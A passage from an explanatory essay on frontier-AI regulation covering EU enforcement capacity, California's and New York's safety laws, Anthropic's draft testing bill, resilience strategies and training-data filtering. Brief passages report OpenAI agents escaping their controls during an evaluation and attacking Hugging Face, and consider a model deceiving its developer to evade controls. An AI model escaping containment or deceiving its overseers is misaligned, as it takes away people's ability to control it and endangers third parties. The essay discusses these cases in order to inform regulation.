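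So the number of inspectors may matter more than the percentage. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A few dozen specialists might be able to watch a handful of frontier developers closely, but they must also deal with the other companies that received the August requests.

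Political pressure could also make a large fine less likely. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A company might reasonably guess that the Commission would hesitate before fining it $1.5 billion for an accident that did little damage.

### American law

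The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. The states have acted first, and their laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

| Law or proposal | Main requirement | Penalty or power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, follow it, and report critical incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
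| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| Schatz-Warner bill | A permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | Introduced in the Senate on September 24, 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation of frontier models | Government can ask a court to block a model | Leaked in October 2026; Anthropic is revising it |

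SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. This is an advantage over laws that apply only once a product goes on sale.

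Under California's law as passed, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. An escape like OpenAI's, which injured nobody, would have to qualify in another way, for instance if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls and so revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. This gap matters because regulators need to hear about harmless escapes while there is still time to prevent a harmful one.

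New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that dropped this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Illinois has since passed a similar bill, SB 315. These laws give the public much more information about the risks, but they don't let officials stop a company from releasing a model that its own tests have shown to be dangerous, as long as the company has made the required disclosures and followed its plan.

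The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, and Congress doesn't seem to have passed an override since.

If Congress overrode California's and New York's laws on frontier models without replacing them, it would remove the country's main binding rules on catastrophic risk. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, and Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argued in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) that Congress should act before developers have to follow a patchwork of conflicting state rules, which would be hardest on small companies. That is a reasonable argument for an override, but the patchwork is still small for frontier models, because California and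 New York require nearly the same things of the same few rich companies.

The Schatz-Warner bill would create the first permanent federal body for this work, according to a summary in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A year-long violation would cost up to $91 million, far more than California can charge for a single violation but only about 6% of the largest European fine for a company with $50 billion in turnover.

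### Testing models like aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted the government to treat frontier models like aircraft, which kill people if they are badly designed. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block any model that failed.

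Anthropic had supported only disclosure laws until then. Amodei says nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 which tests would matter, and a law written too early would have forced companies to do a lot of pointless work. He gives the example of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. When a company commits to a fixed list of requirements, he writes, the unimportant ones may take up 95% of the effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its policy in a week, but amending a law may take Congress years.

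The aircraft comparison depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. A new airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, so any doubt keeps it on the ground. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, reversed that burden. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft didn't require evaluators to have a licence, although Amodei had written in June that the government should authorise and inspect them. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough".

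Suppose evaluators think a new model has a 2% chance of helping somebody cause an epidemic within five years. No aviation regulator would certify a plane with odds like that. But a judge could hardly call that risk "imminent", so the company could probably go ahead under the draft. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than legislation already before Congress, and on this point they seem to be right. Amodei's November proposal was stronger because it required only that the risk to the public be unacceptable.

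There are good reasons to require evidence from the government before it blocks a model. An official who can block any model on a vague suspicion can also punish a company for its politics, and Amodei's June proposal calls for protection against favouritism. But a legislature could require evidence without requiring proof that harm is imminent. For example, it might let officials block a model for 90 days after a failed test and give the company a quick hearing before a judge.

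Testing also has limits that no rule about proof can fix. Engineers have studied plane crashes for a century and know fairly well what makes a wing fail. A test of an AI model shows only what it did with the instructions and tools the testers tried, and someone may find more effective ones after its release. Anyone can also retrain an open-weight model after it passes, whereas an airliner stays more or less as its manufacturer built it.

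The tests themselves can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents escaped during the kind of evaluation that Amodei wants to make compulsory, with safeguards turned off to make the results more accurate. A law that requires more of these tests without setting rules for containment could cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. Europe's duty to reduce the risks of development might cover containment, but only if it applies before a model reaches the market.

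### Who can afford the rules?

Opponents of mandatory testing often say it would protect the biggest AI companies from competition. If testing and security cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while a company with $500 million would spend 4%. The larger company might even welcome the rule because it would burden smaller competitors more.

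Legislators can avoid much of this by setting thresholds, and they mostly have. Most of California's duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. In Europe, anyone who modifies an existing model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original's training compute. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to test it, and chips are a much bigger obstacle for newcomers than paperwork.

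The charge is stronger for open-weight models. Amodei's plan would require developers of advanced models to protect their weights from theft. A company can't do that and also publish them, so a strict version of the rule would in effect ban the most capable open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models. The rule may still be justified, because a dangerous open model can't be recalled, but a legislature that wants such a ban should debate it openly rather than adopt it as a security requirement.

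### Making society harder to hurt

Kapoor and Narayanan, the Princeton researchers who studied AI in the 2024 elections, reject much of this approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish two strategies. Non-proliferation means trying to limit who can have powerful AI, through licences, export controls or restrictions on open models. Resilience means accepting that many people will have it and trying to make society better at preventing attacks, surviving them and recovering.

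They argue that non-proliferation is fragile. Many people know how to build models and the cost of doing so keeps falling, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep control, and a single leak could undo all of them. If only a few companies had powerful AI, a flaw in one company's model could also affect a huge number of users at once.

They would put many of the defences close to where an attack does its damage. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. An email provider can see that the same message, with a suspicious link, went to 50,000 strangers, and can block it whether a person or a machine wrote it.

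The attack on Hugging Face partly supports them. Hugging Face noticed the intruder before OpenAI announced anything, and better protection of the exposed login details would have given the agents less to work with. Willison thinks the incident is the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security. The attackers had used a model that no defender could get, and in that situation restricting release does not stop the attack and may leave the victim less able to defend itself.

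Resilience works best when people can repair a weakness faster than others can exploit it. Software companies can often release a fix within days, but a new vaccine takes months even when everything goes well. A mirror bacterium might not leave enough time to develop countermeasures. Amodei similarly writes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage.

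Governments can combine strategies. Limiting who has a dangerous model can give defenders a few months to prepare, as long as they use the time. But the case for non-proliferation is much weaker if the only plan is to keep the model secret for as long as possible, because the best open-weight models are only months behind.

### Leaving the dangerous parts out

Developers can also reduce the danger by choosing what a model learns. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. No known law required this. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

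The model failed 19% of the tasks, twice the 9.5% it would otherwise have failed. The effect could be larger in a long attack. If an attack required five such tasks to succeed in a row, and each success were independent, the chance of completing it on the first try would fall from 61% to 35%, although an attacker can usually try again.

The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. The new one gained 48 percentage points with the removal and would have gained 57.5 without it, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Much of hacking is ordinary programming applied to somebody else's computer, and Moonshot could not have removed the model's programming ability without ruining the product.

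Removal may work better for knowledge that is rarer and easier to separate from everything else. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the data before training models on it. The models knew much less about these threats but were about as good as before at unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. The safeguards that developers usually add at the end of training are far less durable, and a user with the weights can remove them easily. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody included it in a request, so the method protects mainly against people who don't already have the right documents.

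A government could require filtering for open-weight models, with an exemption for defenders who need the complete version. This would be one of the few advance rules that still protect people after a model is downloaded, because every copy would include the safeguard. But the safeguard has to be in place before the weights are published. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and anyone with enough chips to run the model can now use whatever hacking ability it still had.
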